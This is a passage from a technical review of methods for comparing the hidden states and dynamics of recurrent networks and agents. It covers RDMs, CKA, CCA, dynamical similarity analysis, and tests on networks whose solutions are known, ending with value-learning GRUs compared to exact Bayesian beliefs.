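The last step is to correlate the entries above the diagonal with the same entries of a second RDM, which can come from another network or represent a hypothesis. A "cue" model, for instance, has 0 wherever two conditions share a cue and 1 wherever they don't. To test whether the correlation exceeds chance, the researcher shuffles the condition labels of one RDM many times and recomputes the correlation each time. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used similar randomisation tests, along with multidimensional scaling, which places items on a plane so that the distances between them approximate those in an RDM.

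### Choosing conditions when behaviour is continuous

In a typical imaging experiment, the experimenter picks the pictures and shows each one repeatedly. An agent instead moves through its environment, so the researcher has to divide its behaviour into conditions afterwards, usually by place, time since some event, or action.

The choice of bins limits what the analysis can find, because averaging removes whatever varies within a bin. If the bins are defined only by corridor cell, each average mixes "up" and "down" episodes, and the cue disappears from the RDM even though every hidden state may contain it. Using a separate bin for each combination of cell and cue keeps the cue in the RDM.

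Binning can also confound two variables. An agent that walks straight down the corridor is in cell 20 at step 20, so a model RDM based on place is identical to one based on time. Only episodes in which the agent waits, bumps into a wall or turns back can separate them. The confound is worse when binning by action at the junction, where a good agent goes up exactly when the cue was "up", so the action bins also group the hidden states by the remembered cue.

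Uneven visiting adds a bias. Suppose each of $N$ units varies within a bin with variance $\sigma^2$, and two bins have $m_i$ and $m_j$ independent visits. The expected squared distance between their averages exceeds the true one by

$$N\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{m_i} + \frac{1}{m_j}\right).$$

With 128 units and $\sigma = 0.1$, the excess is 1.28 for two bins with 2 visits each and about 0.013 for two bins with 200 each. Places that the agent rarely visits will therefore look isolated. Splitting the episodes in half, computing the difference between the two bin averages in each half, and taking the inner product of the two differences corrects this. The chance errors in the two halves are independent, so their inner product averages to zero.

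### Slow memories and shared inputs

Hidden states that change slowly produce similar RDMs even if they have nothing else in common. For example, consider two unrelated sets of 128 units, where each unit keeps 90% of its value at every step and adds fresh random noise. If 50 successive steps are treated as 50 conditions, the distances in both RDMs grow with the time gap and then level off. The two RDMs correlate at about 0.9, although activity in one set does not predict activity in the other. GRUs have slow directions even before training, so their RDMs could realistically look similar for this reason alone.

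Shuffling single time steps doesn't control for the correlation that can arise just because both sequences change slowly. The shuffle destroys this slowness, which makes the observed correlation look significant. A fairer test shifts one whole sequence in time relative to the other, or compares only pairs of steps that are the same number of steps apart.

Two agents' RDMs will also agree, without any shared memory or strategy, if the agents receive the same observations and similar observations push each agent's hidden state in similar directions. One correction is a partial correlation that controls for the RDM of the observations themselves. If the two agents' RDMs correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.85 with the observation RDM, the partial correlation is $(0.8 - 0.85^2)/(1 - 0.85^2)$, or 0.28, so most of the apparent agreement came from the shared input. A cleaner solution, where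 the environment allows it, is to choose conditions with identical current observations. The middle of the T-Maze corridor is ideal because any distance between "up" and "down" states there must come from memory. The untrained control helps with both problems.

### Two positions and two contexts

An RDM and a linear decoder can lead to opposite impressions of the same hidden states, even when the conditions are well chosen. Suppose a network has two units. The first is +10 or −10 depending on the agent's position, and the second is +0.1 or −0.1 depending on the context. The four conditions then have the states (±10, ±0.1).

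The squared distance is 0.04 between two states that share a position, 400 between two that share a context, and 400.04 between two that share neither. The position model, which assigns 0 to pairs with the same position and 1 to the rest, has a correlation of almost exactly 1 with this RDM, while the context model has a correlation of −0.5. Yet a linear decoder that uses only the second unit separates the contexts perfectly.

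The correlation of −0.5 with the context model is not evidence against a context signal, because with four conditions the two model RDMs correlate at −0.5 with each other, and any RDM dominated by position will give that figure for context. A rank correlation on the same distances gives 0.87 for position and 0 for context. Squared distances add up over perpendicular directions, so the RDM is exactly 400 times the position model plus 0.04 times the context model. A regression on both models would recover both weights, whereas correlating the RDM with one model at a time obscures the context signal.

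The decoder's accuracy depends on the noise. If both units fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 1, the best linear decoder gets the context right only 54% of the time, so the small distance correctly indicates that the context is hard to decode. With a standard deviation of 0.1 the decoder is right 84% of the time, and with 0.01 it is right practically always. The true distances between the condition means, and so the two RDM correlations, are the same in all three cases. Correlating RDMs discards their overall scale, but how well a decoder works depends on that scale relative to the noise.

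A trained GRU usually adds no noise of its own, so the closest equivalent is the spread of hidden states within a condition. This spread comes from everything the condition leaves out, such as how long the agent took to get there, and it is rarely equal in all directions. Suppose its standard deviation is 10 along the position unit and 0.1 along the context unit. Dividing each unit by its own spread, a simple case of whitening, turns the states into (±1, ±1). The squared distance is then 4 between conditions that differ in one variable and 8 between conditions that differ in both, and the RDM correlates at 0.5 with both models. The decoder is also equally accurate for the two variables, at 84%. After this kind of whitening, the distance between two conditions reflects how well a linear decoder could tell them apart.

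Some analyses instead whiten by the variance across conditions, which doesn't require an estimate of the noise. In this example the result is the same, (±1, ±1). But this method rescales every direction to have the same variance, including any along which the conditions differ only by estimation error.

### CKA and CCA

Two other measures compare whole hidden states directly. Let $X$ be a table with one row for each of $n$ conditions or time steps and one column for each unit of the first network, $Y$ the same for the second, and subtract each column's mean. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

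$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The numerator also equals the sum of products between the matching entries of $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, the two tables of inner products between conditions. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between those tables, and it lies between 0 and 1. Inner products and squared distances determine each other once the data are centred, so CKA is close kin to RSA. Alex Williams, in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, points out that the two are formally equivalent once RSA includes a centring step, though researchers routinely treat them as separate tools.

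Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible, then a further pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With $p_1$ the smaller number of units, a common summary is the mean squared correlation

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}\rho_i^2 = \frac{\lVert Q_Y^\top Q_X \rVert_F^2}{p_1},$$

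where the columns of $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of $X$ and $Y$.

The two measures differ in which changes leave them unaffected. Rotating or reflecting the hidden states, shifting them, or multiplying them all by one number changes neither. An invertible linear transformation can also stretch some directions and shrink others. It leaves CCA unchanged but generally alters CKA. Applied to the position-and-context states, the measures give these scores:

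| Measure | Position | Context | Position, whitened | Context, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDM correlation | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RDM rank correlation | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noiseless linear decoder | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

CCA behaves like the decoder, and CKA behaves like the RDM.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue for CKA because the variance along a direction is informative. Networks that start from different random weights end up with similar large principal components, and gradient descent learns faster along directions with more variance. A measure with CCA's invariance gives the same score to two networks that match only in their large components as to two that match only in their small ones. The argument is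 good for typical networks, but it assumes that the directions that matter have high variance, and the low-variance T-Maze cue in the opening section is a counterexample.

Both measures stay the same when hidden states are rotated, but a GRU's gates act on each unit separately, so a rotated hidden state is generally not the state of any equivalent GRU. Permuting units or flipping their signs still gives an equivalent GRU, while most rotations would require a different kind of network. A CKA of 1 therefore shows that two sets of recorded states have the same shape, but not that the two networks could swap states and continue to work.

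CCA also needs many more conditions than units. Kornblith and colleagues prove that once a network has at least as many units as there are conditions, every measure with CCA's invariance gives the same score to all full-rank representations. With a 128-unit agent and 50 bins as conditions, all the canonical correlations are 1, whatever the agent has learned. SVCCA, a variant, first drops the low-variance components, which makes the result more stable, but in the example above it would keep position and discard context.

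CKA degrades more gradually but is still biased upward. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias. If two networks each have $p$ units containing only independent noise, their expected CKA over $n$ rows is roughly $p/(n + p)$. With 128 units, that is about 0.72 for 50 bins and about 0.025 for 5,000 time steps. A CKA of 0.7 between two agents could therefore be far above chance or no better than chance, depending on the number of rows. When the rows are independent, shuffling the rows of one table and recomputing CKA gives the appropriate chance level.

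### Similarity as average decoding

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) prove in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that several similarity measures are averages over linear readouts, which explains why CCA resembles the decoder.

Let $z$ be a target with one number for each of $M$ conditions. They consider readout weights that make the output $Xw$ align with $z$ while paying a quadratic penalty, with a matrix $G_X$ that specifies the penalty. The best weights are

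$$w^* = \frac{1}{M}\, G_X^{-1} X^\top z.$$

The output is then $Xw^* = K_X z$, with $K_X = \frac{1}{M} X G_X^{-1} X^\top$. A readout of the same target from the second network gives $K_Y z$, and the inner product of the two outputs is $z^\top K_X K_Y z$. Now draw the target at random, so that its entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[z^\top K_X K_Y z\right] = \mathrm{Tr}(K_X K_Y).$$

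Penalising only the size of the weights makes $G_X$ a multiple of the identity, and normalising the average inner product of the decoders' outputs then gives linear CKA. Penalising only the size of the output makes $G_X$ the covariance matrix of the units, and the same calculation gives the mean squared canonical correlation. The GULP distance comes from penalising both, as ridge regression does, and averaging the squared difference between the outputs instead of their inner product.

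The choice of penalty explains the results in the table above. Under CKA's penalty, the readout of position from the states (±10, ±0.1) has outputs of ±100, and the readout of context has outputs of ±0.01. Both always have the right sign, so a classifier that uses only the sign would be 100% accurate on each. But CKA averages the outputs themselves, so the context readout contributes almost nothing to the average. Under CCA's penalty, both readouts have outputs of ±1.

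The theorem equates similarity with the alignment of outputs averaged over all possible labellings of the conditions, not with decoding accuracy. With 100 conditions, "the cue was up" is one direction among many, and most of the others are arbitrary labellings that no agent would need. The hidden state in the opening section has component variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.5 and, for the cue, 0.05. If a second network is identical except that it lacks the cue's direction, the CKA between the two is $\sqrt{45.5/45.5025}$, or 0.99997, although a decoder gets the cue perfectly from the first network and not at all from the second.

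Harvey and colleagues suggest two ways around this. A researcher with a hypothesis can compute $z^\top K_X K_Y z$ for a single chosen target $z$, which gives exactly 0 in the missing-cue example. The smallest eigenvalue of $\frac{1}{2}(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X)$ gives the alignment for the worst possible target. Their analysis covers linear regression and a finite set of conditions, and they leave classifiers and the behaviour of small samples to later work.

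They prove a looser relation for the Procrustes distance, the smallest difference that remains between two sets of states after the best rotation or reflection:

$$\mathcal{P}(X, Y) = \min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert X - YR \rVert_F.$$

If this distance is small for suitably normalised states, the average difference between readouts must be small too. But the average difference can also be small when the distance is large, if the networks differ slightly in many directions. For example, when $K_X$ and $K_Y$ are both scaled to have trace 1, two maximally different shapes can have an average squared readout difference of 2 if the participation ratio of $K_X - K_Y$ is 2, its minimum, but only 0.08 if the ratio is 50.

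### Comparing dynamics with DSA

None of these measures depends on the order of the recorded states, so shuffling the time steps of both networks in the same way leaves CKA unchanged. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to compare how states evolve over time.

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) counts two systems as having the same dynamics if they are topologically conjugate. Systems with update functions $f$ and $g$ are conjugate if some invertible map $\phi$, continuous in both directions, satisfies $g(\phi(x)) = \phi(f(x))$ for every state $x$. This means that applying $\phi$ to a state and then updating with $g$ gives the same result as updating with $f$ and then applying $\phi$. Searching over all such maps is impractical, so DSA compares linear approximations of the two systems instead.

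The approximations are based on the Koopman operator, which uses the idea that a nonlinear system becomes linear if one tracks enough functions of its state. Suppose $x$ becomes $0.9x$ at each step and $y$ becomes $0.5y + x^2$. The second rule is not linear in $x$ and $y$, but $x^2$ becomes $0.81x^2$, so a fixed matrix updates $x$, $y$ and $x^2$ together. Most systems would need infinitely many such quantities, so in practice one has to find a good finite set.

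DSA uses the recent past. It stacks the hidden state at time $t$ with the states at several earlier times into one long vector, a step called delay embedding. It then finds the main directions of these vectors, rescales them to equal variance, keeps the first $r$, and fits by regression the $r \times r$ matrix $A$ that best predicts the next step from the current one. The two networks may have different numbers of units, as long as $r$ is the same for both. Finally it computes

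$$d(A_X, A_Y) = \min_{C^\top C = I} \lVert A_X - C A_Y C^{-1} \rVert_F.$$

The matrix $C$ appears twice because rotating the coordinates changes both the input state and the output state. Ostrow and colleagues found the best $C$ by gradient descent, which took about 200 iterations. One comparison took between 30 seconds and a few minutes on a V100 graphics card. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) describes a faster version.

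A larger distance does not always mean a larger change in the network's memory. In a network whose fitted matrix is diagonal with entries 0.99 and 0.5, changing the 0.99 to 0.9 gives a distance of 0.09 and shortens the slow memory from about 100 steps to about 9. Changing the 0.5 to 0.3 gives a distance of 0.2, more than twice as large, but affects only a component that already fades within a couple of steps. The first change matters more for an agent in a fifty-step corridor, even though its distance is smaller.

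The number of delays and the rank $r$ also affect the result. Ostrow and colleagues recommend choosing them by how well the linear model predicts, but acknowledge that finding the best settings can be hard. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) reports that DSA distinguished its test systems when these settings were well chosen. To save computation, Ostrow and colleagues reduced the data from some of their trained networks to ten principal components before the delay embedding, because they considered the remaining variance negligible. If an agent stores its cue in a low-variance direction, this reduction could remove the cue from the data.

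*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) raises a deeper objection to the restriction to rotations, arguing that a match under rotation is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy. A match is not necessary because the relabelling that connects two conjugate systems need not act as a rotation on the fitted coordinates. For example, the matrix with rows (0.99, 1) and (0, 0.5) describes the same dynamics as the diagonal matrix with entries 0.99 and 0.5, but in skewed coordinates, and the best rotation still leaves a distance of 0.83 between them. DSA's rescaling to equal variance would remove this gap if both recordings covered the same trajectories and no direction had been dropped, but it gives no such guarantee for nonlinear relabellings. A match is not sufficient because the exact Koopman operators of two systems can match under a rotation even when no relabelling of states connects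 the systems. The paper gives an example with Bernoulli shifts, which step along sequences of independent random symbols.

Ostrow and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that someone who only wants to detect conjugacy can search over all invertible matrices, although the resulting score is no longer a true distance. This wider search still permits matches that correspond to no relabelling. Godara and colleagues instead search only over matrices that come from candidate relabellings. In their tests on simple one-variable maps, this method correctly identified as conjugate some systems that DSA scored as different. However, the family of candidates they gave it contained the right answer, which nobody can guarantee for two trained agents.

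*Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) presents a method that learns a smooth invertible map to align two systems' update rules without recorded trajectories. The method suits trained agents better than brains because a researcher can evaluate a GRU's update at any state.

Inputs also cause problems for DSA. An agent's observations have their own patterns over time, and a linear model fitted to the hidden state alone will include those patterns in its estimate of the network's dynamics. The Kempner Institute's *InputDSA* separates the recurrent dynamics from the input-driven dynamics before comparing networks.

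### When the measure changes the conclusion

These differences affect whether researchers conclude that two networks work the same way, because networks can differ in the geometry of their hidden states but have similar dynamics. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained many recurrent networks on the same three tasks. Both CKA and SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture, so that GRUs resembled other GRUs more than they resembled simpler networks. But the networks' dynamics followed similar algorithms across architectures, and DSA later measured only small distances between such networks.

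The same problem arises when researchers score how brain-like vision models are. Soni and colleagues (2024) found that different similarity measures rank models inconsistently. Ahlert and colleagues, in *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024), found low and sometimes negative correlations between models' scores on neural data and their scores on behavioural data. The second result is weaker evidence about the measures, because the scores use different data as well as different formulas.

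Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) examine what a high similarity score requires in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They treat choosing a measure as deciding what one cares about in the two systems, and say that the field lacks clear guidelines for interpreting the scores. Harvey and colleagues cite the 2024 paper's finding that a high Procrustes similarity came with a high CKA in practice, which fits the theorem. Williams recommends reporting several measures. He also warns against treating prediction as similarity, since one network's activity may predict another's well while the reverse prediction fails.

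*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) instead defines similarity without using geometry. Two representations are similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input, so the states (±10, ±0.1) and (±1, ±1) are equivalent. This definition doesn't depend on scale, but it also ignores how easily the rest of the network could extract the information, which the linear decoder was meant to measure.

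*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) proposes judging a measure by whether differences in its scores track differences in behaviour. A recurrent agent's behaviour depends on its output weights, which neither the RDM nor CKA takes into account. Suppose the agent with states (±10, ±0.1) chooses between two actions, and its policy head multiplies the second unit by 50 and the first by 0. The probability of the first action is then 99.3% in one context and 0.7% in the other, regardless of the agent's position.

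## Tests of the methods on networks whose solution is known

Testing whether a similarity measure or a fixed-point plot reflects how a network works requires networks that researchers already understand. Almost all the networks in these tests are supervised, and they are not agents. The experimenter supplies every input and the correct output, and the network's output does not affect its next input. The advantage is that the experimenter knows roughly what the solution should be, and in some cases wrote its equations.

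### Thousands of networks on three tasks

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks like those described earlier: three-channel memory, sine-wave production, and adding up one of two noisy streams. They used four architectures: an ungated network, the GRU, the long short-term memory network (LSTM, an older gated design with a separate memory cell), and a simpler network with only an update gate. They tested each architecture with tanh and with the rectified linear function (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero. They also varied network size (three values) and the strength of the weight penalty (four values), which gave 96 configurations, and trained each from 30 random starts.

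The geometry of the hidden states depended on these choices. Under SVCCA, the networks grouped by architecture and by activation function on all three tasks. They did so even on the memory task, where the trajectories of every architecture roughly traced the corners of a cube in the first three principal components.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the networks' dynamics on the memory task by turning each network's fixed points into a graph. They started 100 runs a short distance from each fixed point and recorded where they ended to estimate the probability of moving from one point to another. A representative network had eight stable points, as Sussillo and Barak's did, and saddles with one to three unstable directions. The graphs were very similar across architectures. On the sine-wave task, the networks had a single fixed point for each requested frequency, with one slightly unstable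 mode that oscillated at close to that frequency.

The agreement is weaker evidence for a universal solution than it first appears. The graph comparison works only between networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so networks that didn't have the most common number, less than 10% of the total, were discarded. This filter excludes networks with an extra memory state or a missing saddle, differences that would count against a universal solution. The task also requires eight distinguishable states, one for each combination of its three binary outputs, so the shared saddles are more informative than the eight shared memories.

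On the adding task, every architecture had an approximate line attractor, but the arrangement of its fixed points varied with the activation function, and the gated networks had many more eigenvalues near 1. Maheswaranathan and colleagues deleted linear modes from the linearised networks, starting with those with the smallest eigenvalues. The ungated network could still add up an input with one mode left, whereas the gated networks needed many. A GRU and an ungated network can therefore both have a line attractor but use very different numbers of modes to add up the input.

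SVCCA did worst in a comparison of trained and untrained ungated networks on the adding task. In one example, two untrained networks both correlated more strongly with a trained tanh network than a trained ReLU network did. The score reflected the activation function more than the ability to do the task. A linear decoder would not have had this problem, because every trained network produced its answer through a linear readout with low error. The decoder and the fixed points both indicate that the trained networks are alike, but SVCCA does not.

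### Similar accuracy, different memories

The decoder and the fixed points can also give conflicting results. In *Understanding and Controlling Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Haviv, Rivkind and Barak (2019) trained GRUs and LSTMs to spot one real picture in a stream of noise images and, when a trigger arrived later, name which of ten classes it belonged to. The pictures were handwritten digits or small photographs, and trials lasted at most 20 steps. Training on the full task at once failed because the networks learned never to name a class, so the study used two curricula. One started with two classes and gradually added the others. The other started with trials of at most six steps and lengthened them.

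Both curricula gave similar accuracy on trials of the trained length. On new digits, LSTMs reached 97.3% with the delay curriculum and 95.2% with the class curriculum. On new photographs, GRUs reached 72.0% with the delay curriculum and 69.8% with the class curriculum. When Haviv and colleagues extended the delay far beyond 20 steps, accuracy fell in every condition but stayed above chance. At these longer delays, accuracy was higher with the delay curriculum for both architectures and both sets of pictures.

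Slow points accounted for the difference. The search for them started from the average hidden state of each class, with the input frozen at the average noise image, and always ended at a slow point that the output layer assigned to the right class. The slower the point, the more accurate the network was on that class after 1,000 steps for digits or 500 for photographs. This relation held for both architectures, with ten networks per condition for digits and five for photographs, and also on a matching task that the networks could learn without any curriculum. As in the earlier one-unit example, short trials hide the difference because a slow drift has too little time to have an effect.

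The output layer is a linear classifier, so its accuracy at the trained delays shows that the class was about equally decodable under both curricula. A decoder fitted to 20-step trials would have missed the difference between the networks. One fitted after 1,000 steps would probably have found it, but a researcher would have had to think of running the network that long. Slow-point speed, computed from the network's update rule, revealed the same difference.

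Haviv and colleagues then intervened on the speeds. After the original 140,000 training steps, they trained for another 5,000 with a penalty on the hidden state's speed at each class's slow point or, to save computation, at each class's average state. Memory at long delays was far better than in control networks that had the same extra training without the penalty, while accuracy at the trained delays barely changed. The intervention is much stronger evidence than the correlation, but the penalty changes the weights, so it may also have altered other properties, such as how strongly the slow points attract nearby states.

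They also traced the slow points backwards through training. Under the class curriculum, the slow point for a new class emerged from the slow point of an existing class. In one run, the point for the digit 8 came from the point for 5, and accuracy on 5 then fell more than accuracy on the other digits. Across three runs, the class whose slow point produced the new one typically lost the most accuracy. So two networks with the same architecture and nearly the same test score can differ internally depending on the order in which they learned.

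### When DSA and geometry disagree

DSA is meant to recover this kind of dynamical difference from recorded activity alone. Ostrow and colleagues tested it on 240 networks of 50 units that had learned the three-channel memory task, again with four architectures and two activation functions. All received the same 64 input sequences. Procrustes distances grouped the networks by architecture, and a linear classifier identified the architecture from those distances with high accuracy. The DSA distances were close to zero, and a linear classifier using them did little better than chance.

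The known answer in this test came from fixed-point analysis, so the result shows that DSA and fixed-point analysis agree on these networks. An insensitive measure would also give near-zero distances everywhere, so it is essential to run the opposite test, on networks with matching geometry but different dynamics.

One test of dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) used three small noisy systems with known equations, each corresponding to a different way of accumulating evidence for a decision. One had two stable points, one had a line attractor, and one had a single stable point at the origin. The inputs to the last two were adjusted until the average trajectories of all three looked the same. Then 100 networks of each type were simulated, with 200 noisy runs per network. Procrustes distances between the average trajectories could not separate the types, but a classifier using DSA distances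 separated them almost perfectly.

The comparison was somewhat uneven, since DSA used the individual noisy runs and Procrustes used only the averages. But more data alone probably doesn't explain the gap. A demonstration in *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* also involves systems with different recurrent flows. Distances based on average trajectories, or on noise correlations at single moments, did not separate these systems, but a transport distance that takes the order of time into account did. The measures that failed lacked information about how one moment depends on the last, and DSA is only one way to use that information.

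Ostrow and colleagues also gradually altered a simulated ring attractor in two tests, and DSA behaved as one would want from a measure of topology. In the first test, they passed the ring's activity through an increasingly steep logistic function, which bent the ring into more dimensions but kept it a ring. The DSA distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to π. In the second, they removed units to open the ring into a line. The distance between the fully opened line and partly closed versions stayed near 0 until the ends almost met, then jumped to nearly π/2.

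However, DSA was sensitive to geometry in the test mentioned earlier, where it wrongly scored one-variable maps as different. For that test, Godara and colleagues relabelled the states of ten versions of the logistic map, $x \to kx(1-x)$ with $k$ between 2 and 4, using the smooth function $x + \theta \sin(\pi x)$. They fitted the linear models to a fixed set of sines and cosines instead of the delayed states that DSA normally uses, which may partly explain the conflicting results. They also report failures with functions derived from the data. DSA thus seems to ignore geometry for some deformations and settings, but it may not do so for a new pair of networks.

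In *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) tested the measures on networks at different stages of learning. The full task combined several simpler ones. The network had to compare two stimuli, hold its choice through a delay, and sometimes pick the weaker stimulus. They trained 72 networks, including GRUs, under each of several schedules. Some networks learned the full task freely. Others first learned some or all of the simpler tasks, then trained on the full task with everything frozen except the input weights. A last group stayed untrained.

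Earlier fixed-point work had found that networks solve a combined task by combining the dynamics for its parts. Guilhot and colleagues therefore expected the fully pretrained networks to be closest to the freely trained ones, followed by the partly pretrained networks and then the untrained ones. DSA gave this order, but CKA and Procrustes did not reliably distinguish the schedules.

However, DSA distance explained only 12% of the variance in the accuracy difference between two networks, over 3,456 comparisons. Among partly overlapping schedules, DSA did not distinguish larger overlaps from smaller ones. On simulated chaotic signals with added noise, DSA distance varied slightly less than the other two measures as the noise changed, but it was also the furthest from zero when the underlying signal was identical. A single DSA distance therefore means little without reference distances, such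 as those between two training runs of the same agent and between a trained and an untrained network.

### How much trained networks vary

Maheswaranathan's networks may have reached similar solutions because their tasks allow no alternative, or because ordinary training tends to find one kind of solution. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) gives good evidence for the second explanation. Its method trains networks one after another and penalises each new one if a linear model can predict its activity from that of the earlier ones. The later networks still solved standard neuroscience tasks, but without fixed-point attractors or slow manifolds. They kept the information in directions that changed over time and encoded the task variables less linearly. Some did better than ordinary networks under difficult conditions outside the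 training range.

These tasks therefore do not require fixed points, and failing to find them does not show that a network has no memory. In the same networks, a linear decoder fitted at one time step would also work poorly at another, because the direction that encodes the variable would have changed. Fitting a separate decoder at each step would help, as long as enough information about the variable can still be decoded linearly.

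Ordinary training also produces different solutions when the task allows more than one. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical hyperparameters gave the same outputs on the training inputs but reached qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a few types. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), only some of the trained networks developed a phase code, which stores a number in the timing of an oscillation. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for the same task and loss, although the relative independence of the units that produced the slowest rhythm mostly persisted across runs.

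Even the number of fixed points can depend on the architecture. In *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) trained ungated networks, GRUs and LSTMs to sort spoken-style requests into seven intents, such as finding a film. Based on earlier work on text classification, they expected a six-dimensional arrangement of attractors, but they found a limited number of attractors. The numbers of attractors and saddles varied with the type of cell and the network's parameters. This is a direct exception to the universality result, though the task uses natural data and has a less regular structure than three binary memories.

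A plot of one agent's fixed points is therefore evidence about that agent. To attribute the structure to the task, a researcher would need several training runs, preferably with more than one architecture. If the runs produce distinct types of structure, an average over them may not describe any of those types.

### What changes when the network chooses its inputs

CKA and SVCCA scores are weak evidence of whether two trained agents work alike. A low score is especially weak evidence of a difference if the agents' architectures or activation functions differ, and systems with different attractors can score high because they follow the same average path. Agreement in fixed points or DSA is more informative, but it depends on the inputs. The supervised experiments could give every network the same inputs, whereas two agents that act differently soon receive different observations, which in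 turn affect their hidden states.

A one-unit example shows how badly this can mislead DSA. Suppose the unit keeps half its value and adds its observation:

$$h_{t+1} = 0.5\,h_t + x_t.$$

If the observations are independent noise, a regression of the unit's next state on its current one gives 0.5. If the unit's actions instead lead to observations $x_t = 0.4\,h_t$ plus noise, the regression gives 0.9. The apparent time constant rises from about 1.4 steps to about 9.5, even though the network is unchanged, because part of the memory is now in the environment. A decoder would also recover the stored value for longer, but it would not reveal where the memory was held.

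The Kempner Institute's InputDSA addresses this by including the input in the fitted model. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) applies it to agents, fitting

$$h_{t+1} = A\,h_t + B\,s_t,$$

where $s_t$ contains the current observation, the previous action and the previous reward. The method then compares the systems' controllability matrices, which collect $B$, $AB$, $A^2B$ and so on, the effects of an input after one, two, three and more steps. The resulting distance splits into one part for the internal dynamics and another for how inputs enter. The study selected 100 networks across three reinforcement-learning environments and compared the dynamics of the ten best and ten worst. Its networks are reservoirs, whose recurrent weights stay fixed while other parts learn, so it demonstrates that the method can run on agents but not that it recovers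 what a trained GRU has learned.

In the one-unit example, adding $x_t$ to the regression recovers the correct coefficients, 0.5 and 1, in both environments, as long as the observations contain some noise. If $x_t$ equals $0.4\,h_t$ exactly, every pair of coefficients with $A + 0.4B = 0.9$ fits equally well, including those of a network that does not use its input and keeps 90% of its value at each step. An agent with a nearly deterministic policy in a predictable environment comes close to this situation, and more recordings of the same behaviour won't resolve the ambiguity.

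Someone who has the agent's weights can get around the problem by replaying one fixed sequence of observations, actions and rewards through both networks, as the supervised tests did, or by computing the GRU's derivatives directly. They can also add small disturbances to the hidden state, in place of the internal noise that made the three decision systems distinguishable. The replayed sequence should stay close to what both agents normally encounter, because otherwise the comparison may be precise only about states that neither agent ever visits.

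## Value-learning GRUs compared with exact Bayesian beliefs

Hennig and colleagues avoided the problem of agents that choose their own inputs by training GRUs that only predict reward and take no actions. Their tasks were small enough to compute the belief state directly. They applied linear decoders and dynamical analysis to the same networks and compared the results of both with the belief state, so the study is probably the most direct test so far of whether the two methods agree.

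### Two tasks with an odour and a delayed reward

The tasks come from experiments in which mice smelled an odour and usually received a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. One time step in the model is 200 milliseconds, so the delay lasts 6 to 14 steps, most often about 10. After the reward, at least ten steps pass before the next odour. At each step the network observes an odour, a reward or nothing. A reward follows every odour in Task 1 but only 90% of odours in Task 2, where no signal marks the unrewarded trials.

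Hennig and colleagues described both tasks with the same 25 micro-states, which combine the phase of the trial with the time elapsed in that phase. States 1 to 14 are the steps after an odour when a reward is coming. States 15 to 24 are the first ten steps of the wait between trials. In state 25, the next odour arrives with a probability of 1/8 at each step.

In Task 1 the belief is always certain, because the last odour or reward and the number of steps since then determine the micro-state. Decoding the belief is therefore the same as decoding elapsed time. Only Task 2 leaves doubt about the current state. After an odour, the probability that a reward is still coming starts at 0.90. It falls to about 0.79 after ten steps without a reward and 0.30 after thirteen, and it is zero after fourteen.

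This doubt makes a late reward more surprising than an early one, instead of less. *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network*, a later study of similar networks that learn through random feedback, uses a simpler version with only two possible reward times. If early and late rewards are equally likely and one always comes, a late reward is fully expected by the time it arrives, so its temporal-difference error is zero. If instead 30% of trials have an early reward, 30% a late one and 40% none, the expected reward, ignoring discounting, is 0.6 just before the early time and 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, just before the late time. The error is then 0.40 for an early reward and 0.57 for a late one. Dopamine activity in the mice showed the same reversal, decreasing with the reward's delay in Task 1 and increasing with it in Task 2.

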